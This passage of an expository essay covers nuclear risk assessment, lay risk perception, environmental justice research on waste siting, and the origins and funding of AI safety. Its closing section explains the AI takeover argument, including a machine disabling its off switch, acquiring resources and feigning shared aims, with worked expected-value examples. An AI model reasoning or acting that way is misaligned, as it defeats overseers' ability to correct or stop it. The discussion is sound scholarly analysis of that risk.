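or about once in 170,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). About half the time, power returns soon enough to run the equipment that protects the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. If it does not, the building has about a 0.6 chance of bursting from the pressure. Multiplying by 0.5 and 0.6 gives a large release of radioactivity about once in 550,000 reactor-years.

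Such a calculation can go wrong when one event disables several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The backup system's chance of failure is only 0.00004 when grid power is available. Losing the grid makes failure nearly four times as likely, partly because two reactors at the plant shared an emergency generator. An analyst who simply multiplied the ordinary failure rates would have missed this increase.

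### Reactors and meteorites

Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of all the sequences and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, as the United States expected to have by about 1980, the chance of a meltdown would be 1 in 200 each year. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident it calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterward, with a probability of about one in a billion.

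The executive summary, which far more people read than the rest, set these figures beside other disasters in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Airplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

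The comparison with meteorites made the risk sound absurdly small, but the table counts only people who would die within about a year, and radiation can also cause cancer decades later. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly probability per reactor would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for a total of several thousand. The team pointed out that these would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers a year that the same population would have anyway, but they would still harm the people who got them. The team also stated that its estimates excluded deliberate acts such as sabotage.

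### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists did so in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Four of his six colleagues came from a national laboratory, the Environmental Protection Agency, the power companies' research institute and Princeton, so the group included both insiders and skeptics.

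Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but harshly criticized how Rasmussen's team had used it. They couldn't tell whether the estimate of core melts was too high or too low, but they were certain its margin of error was "greatly understated". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted the method could ever show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone had established.

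Lewis and colleagues called the study's method of estimating earthquake risk incorrect. Suppose that each of two safety systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an earthquake. Both fail one time in a million if the failures are independent, and one time in 1,000 if the systems always fail together. The study's analysts did not know which was closer to the truth, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gives about 3 in 100,000. But an earthquake shakes the entire plant, so it can disable both systems at once. Two UCLA researchers who had made different assumptions thought that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

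The group also thought that too few independent people had checked the work. A large share of the Americans competent to review it worked in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". One company that reviewed the draft told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found were still in the final version. This is fairly direct evidence that the field's origins affected which mistakes came to light, though the company's frankness shows that the inhibitions were not total.

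Some of the errors made reactors look too dangerous. The analysts had given little credit to operators who improvise well in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a serious fire in 1975. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

In 1975 the NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. But it wanted its staff to use the method more widely, for example to compare designs and decide which problems to study first.

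### Three Mile Island and the later record

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

The accident supported an important part of Rasmussen's work, even though it seemed to discredit the work as a whole. His team had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a core melt in this type of reactor than large pipe breaks did, and that human error mattered a great deal. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect these findings. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. This focus looks like the kind of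 organizational frame Eden found among the war planners.

Engineers in the industry had an even more specific warning. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling for a time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors, urged it to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by the time the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. Industry insiders had the means to see the danger and used them, but the response failed, much as it had in the military organizations that handled nuclear weapons.

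The record since then suggests that the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too low, but not absurdly so. The world's power reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The rate is therefore about one in 4,000 reactor-years. Including partial melts in a few early reactors would raise the count.

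The three Fukushima reactors failed together, so a fairer test of the estimate counts them as one accident, for a total of three. If the estimate were right, we would expect one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + ½), or about 8 percent. For the United States alone, where one core has melted in about 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one would be about 22 percent. The American figure is the fairer test because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled plants and Chernobyl had a very different design, but a single accident can't settle much.

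Fukushima was a large-scale common-cause failure. A tsunami flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors lost their cooling. Rasmussen's team had mentioned tidal waves but expected them to add little to the risk, while Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the events that could disable several systems at once. The accident also showed that a count of early deaths can miss much of the harm. Radiation killed no one in the first weeks, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Rasmussen's team had estimated how much land people might have to abandon, but left that estimate out of the comparison that became famous.

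The method itself is still in use. The NRC says probabilistic risk assessment plays a major role in its regulation, and describes the 1975 study as the first full-scope use of the technique.

### How lay people judge risk

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who worked in Oregon, came to the subject from research on how people make decisions. They tested Starr's ideas by asking people directly. Starr's own engineering school published the first version of this work, *How safe is safe enough?* (1977), by Fischhoff and others. In the study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. They thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. But, as Starr had claimed, they would accept more risk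 for more benefit, and still more when the risk was voluntary.

The participants also rated each risk on nine qualities, such as how controllable it was, how well scientists understood it and how much dread it inspired. These ratings tended to cluster in two groups, one reflecting how dreadful and deadly a risk seemed and the other how new and poorly understood it was. Nuclear power scored high on both.

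The psychologists' paper *Rating the Risks* (1979) compared three groups of lay people with 15 experts on risk. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths a year, with a correlation of 0.92, so they seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The correlation for the lay groups was between 0.50 and 0.62. Students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

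Ignorance of the statistics explains only part of the gap. Lay people expected nuclear power to kill very few people in an average year, but almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous one. Rasmussen's team had put its worst case at 3,300 early deaths. The lay estimates may well have been too high, but it is reasonable to care about how bad a disaster could be as well as the yearly average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, called the lay model of risk much richer than that of most experts. Later research found that people also care whether those who bear a risk share in its benefits, which a death toll does not show.

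The three psychologists began as outsiders to nuclear engineering but did not remain so for long. All three worked on *Acceptable Risk*, a study that the NRC funded and that Hacking judged independent.

### Race, sex and perceived risk

The early surveys had few respondents, mostly from one town. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) later used a national survey to examine whether the experts' calm might also reflect who the experts were. Interviewers telephoned 1,512 people between November 1992 and January 1993, and about half of those they approached took part. Respondents rated 25 hazards on a scale from almost no health risk to high risk.

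White men gave lower risk ratings than white women on all 25 hazards. But men and women of color differed significantly only on stress, which makes a biological explanation of the gender gap unlikely. A minority of white men accounted for the difference between white men and everyone else. When Flynn and colleagues set aside the 246 white men with the lowest ratings, the average for the other 370 matched that of everyone else.

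Those 246 men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents. About 63 percent of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40 percent of the others. Some 32 percent thought society could impose a very small risk on people without their consent, compared with 21 percent of the others. Income, education and politics did not explain away the effect of race and sex.

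Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less danger because they create, manage and benefit from so much of it, but said that their data could not fully test this. They noted that the people who urged the public to accept technological risks were themselves mostly white men. Other research had found that female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did, so shared scientific training had not removed the difference. Actual exposure may also explain part of the difference in perceived risk, since people of color were much more likely to report serious environmental health problems where they lived.

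Among later studies, *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, based on another national survey, again found that white men rated risks lower than other groups did, and *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* found the same pattern in a heavily polluted part of Louisiana. But *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* cites evidence that Taiwanese-American men also rate health and technology risks low. Neither being white nor lacking power can fully explain the differences, and none of these surveys shows that the low ratings were wrong.

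### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, studied a case in which experts made a mistake that people could check. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive cesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in northwestern England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. Its scientists expected the contamination to decline quickly and told farmers the ban would last about three weeks.

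They had based this forecast on clay soils, which bind cesium so that plants cannot easily take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soils in which cesium stays available, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The government soon extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions in Britain did not end until 2012.

Farmers told Wynne that the scientists ignored farmers' knowledge of their own land and animals. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral they hoped would absorb the cesium, on plots of land and fenced sheep into them. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for this reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs in the valleys longer, though the valley grass was scarce and the farmers needed it for winter feed.

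Officials first attributed the cesium to Chernobyl, but many farmers suspected that some of it came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a serious fire had broken out in 1957. Scientists later found that around half of the cesium predated Chernobyl and came from weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had reason to distrust the authorities, who had long kept the details of that fire secret.

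Wynne's study is strong evidence that experts can overlook useful knowledge because of who holds it. But listening to the farmers would have corrected only some of the errors. They knew how sheep graze and how much the ground varies from one field to the next, but not how cesium behaves in peat, and soil scientists had to explain why the forecast had failed. The farmers were also specialists in their own work, so their success is weak evidence about the judgment of the general public.

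### When lay judgment errs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Risk and Reason* (2002), accepts that people have good reasons to care about fairness and control, but argues that when experts and lay people disagree, the experts often know more of the facts. People overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how unlikely a terrible outcome is, and forget that avoiding one risk may create another. A government that follows public fear may spend a great deal on a small danger while a larger one continues to kill people. Coal smoke, for instance, has killed far more people than reactor accidents.

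The psychologists' own experiments support much of this. When they asked students and League members to estimate how many Americans died of each of 41 causes, people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed roughly 15 times as many. Concerns about fairness or control can't justify that answer, because the question was only about the number of deaths.

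## Toxic waste, race and the environmental movement

Researchers need a list of polluting sites and a census to check whether Americans of color really live closer to pollution, as their answers to surveys of perceived risk suggested. This work began in earnest in the United States in the 1980s. Residents, churches and civil rights groups started most of it, while the big environmental organizations had other priorities. The subject, now called environmental justice, concerns how a society divides pollution and protection among groups.

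### Wilderness, law schools and the Ford Foundation

The oldest American environmental organizations set out to protect land and wildlife. The Sierra Club dates from 1892, and its first president, John Muir, campaigned to protect California's mountains. The early advocates were mostly white, Protestant and well-to-do, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

Around 1970 lawyers and scientists founded a new kind of group that sued polluters and government agencies. Sabin (2015), in *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order*, names the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Center for Law and Social Policy and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund as the most prominent. All four began between 1967 and 1971, and most of their money came from the Ford Foundation. They delayed the Alaskan oil pipeline for more than three years, defeated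 a plan for a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and helped push the pesticide DDT off the American market.

Credentials mattered a great deal. In 1968, a group of Yale law students circulated a plan for an environmental law firm that would represent victims of pollution. One reader cared little about the details but said of their résumés, "Our eyes popped out." At Ford's recommendation, the students merged with New York lawyers who were fighting a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River, according to the archival directory SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*. Ford launched the combined organization with $410,000 and had given it $2.6 million by 1977, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

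Ford was paying attention to race. Its grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The environmental lawyers took a civil rights group, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, as a model, and one of the fund's directors sat on NRDC's first board. Public Advocates, another firm Ford funded, helped stop freeways in nine states by using laws that protected poor people from displacement. The Center for Law and Social Policy's application to Ford cited a 1966 case in which the United Church of Christ had won the public the right to be heard by federal broadcasting regulators.

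The founders had the legal tools and the contacts to study who lived next to pollution, and some of their neglect was a choice. In the early 1970s the Sierra Club asked its members whether it should concern itself with the conservation problems of the urban poor and ethnic minorities, and 58 percent were opposed. Those members didn't have a blind spot, because they had considered the subject and given it low priority.

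### The environment of the workplace

In *Forcing the Spring*, a history first published in 1993, Gottlieb (2005) argues that environmentalism has had two branches since the early 1900s. One dealt with the natural environment and became the more professional and widely accepted of the two. The other dealt with the places where people live and work, and descended from the reformers who tried to improve life in industrial cities.

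Gottlieb treats Alice Hamilton as Muir's equal. Hamilton, a physician, investigated which jobs were poisoning workers with lead and other substances. Sicherman (2003), in *Alice Hamilton*, describes her as a founder of industrial toxicology in the United States and Harvard's first woman professor. Hamilton's work shows that half a century before Ford made its grants, researchers knew how to trace an illness to a factory and ask which groups it affected.

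Gottlieb is an environmental activist as well as a historian, and his broad definition of the movement caused controversy. Workplace health already had its own specialists, which is a better reason for conservationists to have left factory hazards to others than to have neglected waste. Once environmental groups were suing over pesticides and air pollution, the health of people living near a dump was clearly their concern too.

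### The landfill in Warren County

In 1978 someone illegally dumped PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment, along 241 miles of North Carolina roads. *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills*, a 1983 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, describes how the state looked for a place to bury the contaminated soil. The state considered more than 90 locations and narrowed them to two it judged about equally good. Chatham County owned one and refused to sell it. The other was in Warren County, where 60 percent of the residents were Black and 30 percent were poor.

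Two lawsuits held up construction for three years. In July 1982 the local NAACP chapter asked a federal court to stop the landfill, arguing that it was racial discrimination. The court refused, partly because nobody had suggested in the earlier hearings and lawsuits that race was a motive. Residents and the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice then tried to block the site with civil disobedience, and the police made more than 500 arrests.

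GAO's account contains no evidence that officials chose Warren County because its people were Black. But it shows how a procedure that never mentions race can still favor some communities, since Warren County's residents lacked the power to refuse that another county's government had.

House members James Florio and Walter Fauntroy asked GAO to look for a wider pattern. In eight southeastern states, GAO found four hazardous waste landfills that were not attached to an industrial plant. Black people made up 90, 66, 52 and 38 percent of the population in the four census areas that contained the landfills, and at least 26 percent of residents in each area were poor. GAO did not examine why the sites were chosen, who lived there at the time, how the areas compared with others in the same state or whether the landfills endangered anyone.

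The question had come up in Houston a little before the protest, when the sociologist Robert Bullard began mapping garbage dumps for a lawsuit that Black residents filed in 1979. There, too, the people living near the waste had raised the issue first.

### The church's study

The United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice published the first national study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, in 1987. The church paid for it from a collection called Neighbors in Need and hired a New York research firm, Public Data Access. The commission acknowledged that the study departed from its usual methods of protest.

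The researchers compared the ZIP codes of 415 commercial facilities that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste with ZIP codes that had no such facility. On average, people of color made up 12 percent of the population in ZIP codes without a facility and 24 percent in those with one. In ZIP codes with two or more facilities, or with one of the country's five largest landfills, the figure was 38 percent. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or house values did, though GAO later pointed out that the published report lacked detailed data to support this claim.

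The study also covered about 18,000 abandoned or closed toxic sites, with less striking results. Three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with such a site, but so did more than half of all Americans.

The commission gave two reasons why communities of color had taken little part in disputes over waste. The first was that the environmental movement had historically been "white middle and upper-class in its orientation", which supports the view that the movement's origins mattered. The second was that people facing poverty, unemployment and bad housing had more urgent problems, and that the promise of jobs could make a waste facility hard to refuse. The second reason would have applied even if environmental groups had recruited differently.

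The commission also called for research on health, but this became a clear case of undone science. Eight years later, GAO found virtually no work on whether waste sites harmed minorities or poor people more than others.

### How the choice of area changes the answer

In 1994 the sociologist Douglas Anderton and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts reached a different conclusion. Waste Management, Inc., and an industry institute had funded their study. They used census tracts, which have about 4,000 people each and are usually smaller than ZIP codes, and looked only at metropolitan areas. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) reports that Black people made up 14.5 percent of the population in tracts with a facility and 15.2 percent in tracts without one. The best predictor of a facility was the share of residents who worked in manufacturing.

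But when Anderton's group widened the area to all the tracts within 2.5 miles of a facility, the Black share was 24.7 percent, compared with 13.6 percent elsewhere. The group concluded that there was no consistent national pattern. One could equally conclude that the difference was large and that a single tract was too small to reveal it.

The four landfills in GAO's 1983 report illustrate the problem. GAO also published figures for neighboring census areas whose borders lie within about four miles of each landfill, and we can combine these with the figures for the area that contains it.

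| Landfill | Black share, landfill's own area | Black share, with neighboring areas | Black share, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumter County, Alabama | 90% | 80% | 26% |
| Warren County, North Carolina | 66% | 60% | 22% |
| Chester County, South Carolina | 52% | 41% | 30% |
| Sumter County, South Carolina | 38% | 65% | 30% |

The landfill in Sumter County, South Carolina, was in an area with 849 people, 38 percent of them Black. The three neighboring areas had 607, 404 and 724 people and were 92, 74 and 69 percent Black. Together, the four areas had 2,584 people, about 65 percent of them Black. In Chester County, including the neighboring areas removes the Black majority. Three of the four landfills have Black majorities around them with or without the neighboring areas, but including those areas replaces Chester with Sumter among the three.

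Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, found that almost half of the country's commercial hazardous waste facilities were within a quarter of a mile of the edge of their census tract, so many of their closest neighbors lived in a different tract. A study that compares tracts with and without a facility counts those neighbors as living away from it. Tracts also range from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so someone in a very large tract may live many miles from the facility there.

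Mohai and Saha mapped 608 facilities and compared the two methods using the same census. People of color made up 25.4 percent of the population in tracts with a facility and 24.2 percent in the others. When the researchers instead compared tracts that lay mostly within a mile of a facility with the rest, the figures were 46.2 percent and 24.0 percent. After allowing for income, education and occupation, they found that race helped predict facility locations only in the comparison by distance.

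Because the facilities and the census were the same, the method must have caused the difference. The distance method also suits the question better, since people who worry about a waste site care how far away it is, not whether a census boundary separates them from it.

Measuring by distance does not always reveal a disparity. GAO used this method on a national sample of 295 municipal landfills, which take household garbage. At 73 percent of those in metropolitan counties, minorities made up a smaller share of the people living within a mile than of those in the rest of the county. Landfills need a lot of land, so many are on the outskirts of cities, while other waste facilities can fit into industrial districts. The strongest evidence of racial inequality therefore concerns commercial hazardous waste facilities.

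### Did industry money matter?

GAO's 1995 report lists the sponsors of ten studies of waste sites. The two studies the church paid for, one jointly with the NAACP, found that minorities were more likely to live near the sites. Neither of the two with industry money found a consistent disparity. Of the other six, one found a disparity, two had mixed results and three found none. The results closely match the sponsors' interests, but ten studies of different kinds of sites are too few to prove much.

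The later history of Anderton's group suggests that money was not the main cause of its conclusion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the group $263,470 for further work from 1995 to 1997 (Anderton, 1997, *A National Evaluation of Equity in Hazardous Waste Sites*). "Demographics of dumping II", one of the papers that EPA lists under this grant, again found no racial disparity. The group had kept its general approach under the new funder. Industry may still have influenced the debate by choosing whom to fund in the first place.

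### Who was there first

Even a perfect map of a disparity does not show how it arose. Companies may put facilities where people of color already live, or a facility may lower house prices, so that people who can afford to leave do and poorer people move in. None of the ten studies that GAO reviewed could distinguish between these explanations, because none followed neighborhoods over time.

*Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) tracked the population within three kilometers of 319 toxic waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, using the census closest to each opening date to establish who lived there when the facility arrived. In every period, people of color were already overrepresented in these areas. Their share often kept growing afterward, but in most cases it had already been growing for a decade or two. Mohai and Saha think neighborhoods undergoing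 such a change attract facilities, perhaps because their residents are losing political influence.

This is good evidence against the idea that people simply moved toward the waste, but weaker evidence about motives. Mohai and Saha conclude that racial discrimination and a lack of political power best explain the pattern. However, census data cannot show whether a company targeted Black neighborhoods or went wherever it expected the least resistance. Their study also included only facilities still operating in 1999, so any that had closed by then are missing.

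### The letters of 1990

In January 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenants Organization of Louisiana wrote to the large environmental groups known as the Group of Ten, which included the Sierra Club, NRDC and the Environmental Defense Fund. In March the SouthWest Organizing Project of Albuquerque, New Mexico, sent its own letter with more than 100 signatures. Both organizations accused the groups of hiring almost no people of color and of making decisions about their communities without consulting them. The SouthWest Organizing Project also told the groups to stop working in communities of color until 35 to 40 percent of their staff were people of color.

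Several of the groups promised to change, and some started programs on environmental justice, but their staffs diversified slowly. In 2014 the sociologist Dorceta Taylor surveyed nearly 300 environmental organizations, government agencies and foundations. She found that people of color made up no more than 16 percent of the staff in any of the three categories, when they were more than a third of the US population. Later surveys by Green 2.0, a group that campaigns for diversity in the movement, have found higher shares, though organizations that have made progress may be more willing to answer.

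Staff figures are only an indirect measure of what an organization notices, since the racial makeup of a staff doesn't determine whether it studies race. But nearly 25 years after the letters, lack of awareness could no longer explain the slow pace of change. The groups still recruited through familiar networks and depended on donors who had joined to protect wild places.

### From an executive order to its revocation

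The federal government responded faster than the environmental groups. The church had asked for an office at EPA, an advisory council and a presidential order. EPA set up an office in 1992 and later created the council. On February 11, 1994, President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to make environmental justice part of their work.

The order changed procedures more than it changed where waste went. It gave nobody a new right to sue. In 1995, federal rules kept waste facilities off floodplains and earthquake faults but did not address who lived nearby. State and local governments still approved the sites, and EPA's own permit process usually began after that approval.

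President Joe Biden went further with Justice40, which aimed to direct 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal spending to disadvantaged communities. Officials identified these communities with a screening tool that combined climate and environmental burdens with socioeconomic indicators, as Wang, Apte and colleagues explain, but did not use race as an indicator.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked both the 1994 order and the one behind Justice40. He revoked the 1994 order as part of an order against diversity programs, which his administration considered illegal discrimination. EPA took its public mapping tool, EJScreen, offline and announced that it would close its environmental justice offices. Outside groups have preserved the tool's data. The dispute over the policy is mainly about values and law, so a better count of people living near waste sites would not have settled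 it.

Some states have kept their own rules. A 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to consider a community's existing pollution before they allow certain new facilities, and lets them refuse a permit on those grounds.

In October 2025 Tufts Now's *Tufts researchers develop a scoring system to prioritize cleanup at polluted sites* (2025) described a study that found minority populations disproportionately exposed to sites on the federal cleanup list, including many where cleanup was late or had not begun. In June 2026 researchers at the federal National Cancer Institute reported that waste sites with cancer-causing chemicals were more common near marginalized communities, according to NPR Illinois' *Study finds waste sites with cancer-causing chemicals more common near marginalized communities* (2026). They cautioned that the sites are regulated and that neighbors' exposure may depend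 on the chemical, the site's age and how well it is run.

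## The founders of AI safety and the danger they saw first

Unlike research on environmental justice, which began with people who lived next to the danger, AI safety began with people who looked forward to the technology they later warned about. In the 1990s transhumanists, who hope to overcome aging and other limits of human biology, gathered on email lists such as the Extropians'. The members included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, wrote there too. They expected machines to become much more intelligent than people, an idea few computer scientists then thought worth discussing.

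### From an email list to an Oxford institute

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build a superhuman AI quickly and assumed that such an intelligent mind would also be good. Within a few years he decided that this was a mistake, and the institute turned to making such a machine safe. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes a similar change among transhumanists generally. Some of the technologies they most wanted were also the most dangerous, so people who began by studying the benefits gradually noticed the harms.

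Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One of Bostrom's examples was a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

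In 2005, James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford University more than £70 million. A small part of this paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which at first employed him and three other researchers. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its first major project, funded by the European Union, concerned the ethics of human enhancement. The staff had to seek academic grants, and some of the resulting work had little to do with the questions they cared about most. The early funders therefore probably delayed the institute's work on AI more than they encouraged it.

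AI became a major subject at the Future of Humanity Institute only after 2009, when one chapter of a book Nick Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest. That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It closed in 2024 after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

The institute had also helped start a blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. The blog led to LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, in 2009. Yudkowsky published long series of essays on both sites, and many prominent safety researchers say his writing, including a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field.

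The philanthropic movement of effective altruism brought in many more people. At first its members concentrated on global poverty and disease. Many turned to AI because of longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously. Bostrom once estimated that the future could contain 10^54 years of life. Suppose this estimate has a 1 percent chance of being right, and a donation reduces the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20. Its expected value is

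10^54 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^32 years of life,

which is vastly more than everyone alive today has left. Many effective altruists distrust such calculations, because a swindler could justify any demand by promising a large enough reward. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, adds that people who worry about AI mostly expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial, so they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities.

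Effective altruists also ask how neglected a problem is and how much anyone can do about it. According to Beard and Torres, this led many to focus on AI rather than nuclear war or climate change, even if they did not consider it the most likely catastrophe.

### The donors

Money was scarce until 2015. Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, were among the Singularity Institute's main early supporters. Larger sums followed:

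| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | $10 million | Research grants through the Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | OpenAI, over three years |
| February–June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $132 million committed | All its causes, including AI |
| January 2024 to late 2025 | Coefficient Giving | More than $205 million | Work on "navigating transformative AI" |

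Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The last figure comes from Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

The FTX Future Fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that tested its assumptions about the future of AI. Two months later the exchange went bankrupt, and Nick Beckstead, who had led the fund, wrote that the prizes would very likely go unpaid. The contest is some evidence against the charge that this community avoids criticism, although the fund chose which assumptions to test.

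Some donors also had a financial stake in AI. Tallinn led the first investment round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and FTX invested $500 million in it the next year. Concern for safety also contributed to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews conducted with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, the safety researcher Daniel Filan compared this to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

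### Who was there and who was missing

The Oxford institute recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the AI safety community, found a similar mix in the wider field, which drew on computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and some philosophy. Sociologists, historians and lawyers were rare at the start. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an insider's essay, adds that few of the early leaders had built companies or movements, and that their culture admired the lone technical genius.

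This affected how researchers stated the problem. They often spoke of giving a machine "human values", as if these were a list somebody could write down. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, objected in *Big Picture AI Safety* that norms come from how people deal with one another, and that they keep changing. During the pandemic, for example, a machine that followed signs telling people to wear masks would have been wrong about the rules, because the signs stayed up long after most people had stopped obeying them.

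### The argument for an AI takeover

The founders argued that people might build a machine much better than humans at achieving its goals. Its builders would probably fail to specify exactly what they wanted, so its goal would differ from theirs. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so the machine would have a reason to acquire them. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal or switching it off, because either would leave the goal unachieved. It might even pretend to share its operators' aims until they could no longer stop it.

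Philosophers defended the assumption that an intelligent machine could have a harmful or pointless goal. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In 2003 he illustrated this with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and that uses up the Earth to do so. If he is right, we can't count on a superintelligent machine to work out that what it is doing is wrong and stop, as the young Yudkowsky had assumed it would.

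Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, explains why a machine would resist shutdown. Suppose Bostrom's machine will make 1,000 paper clips if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it will make 500 paper clips on average. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as making 10 paper clips, it will make 990. It will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that many kinds of goals would produce such behavior.

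This conclusion depends on the machine being certain of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley considered a machine that tries to do what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If the machine simply acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner stop it, and the owner stops only harmful actions, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. It loses this reason if it becomes sure what the owner wants or if the owner often makes mistakes. An owner who stopped it at random half the time would bring the average down to 1, below the 2 it gets by simply acting.

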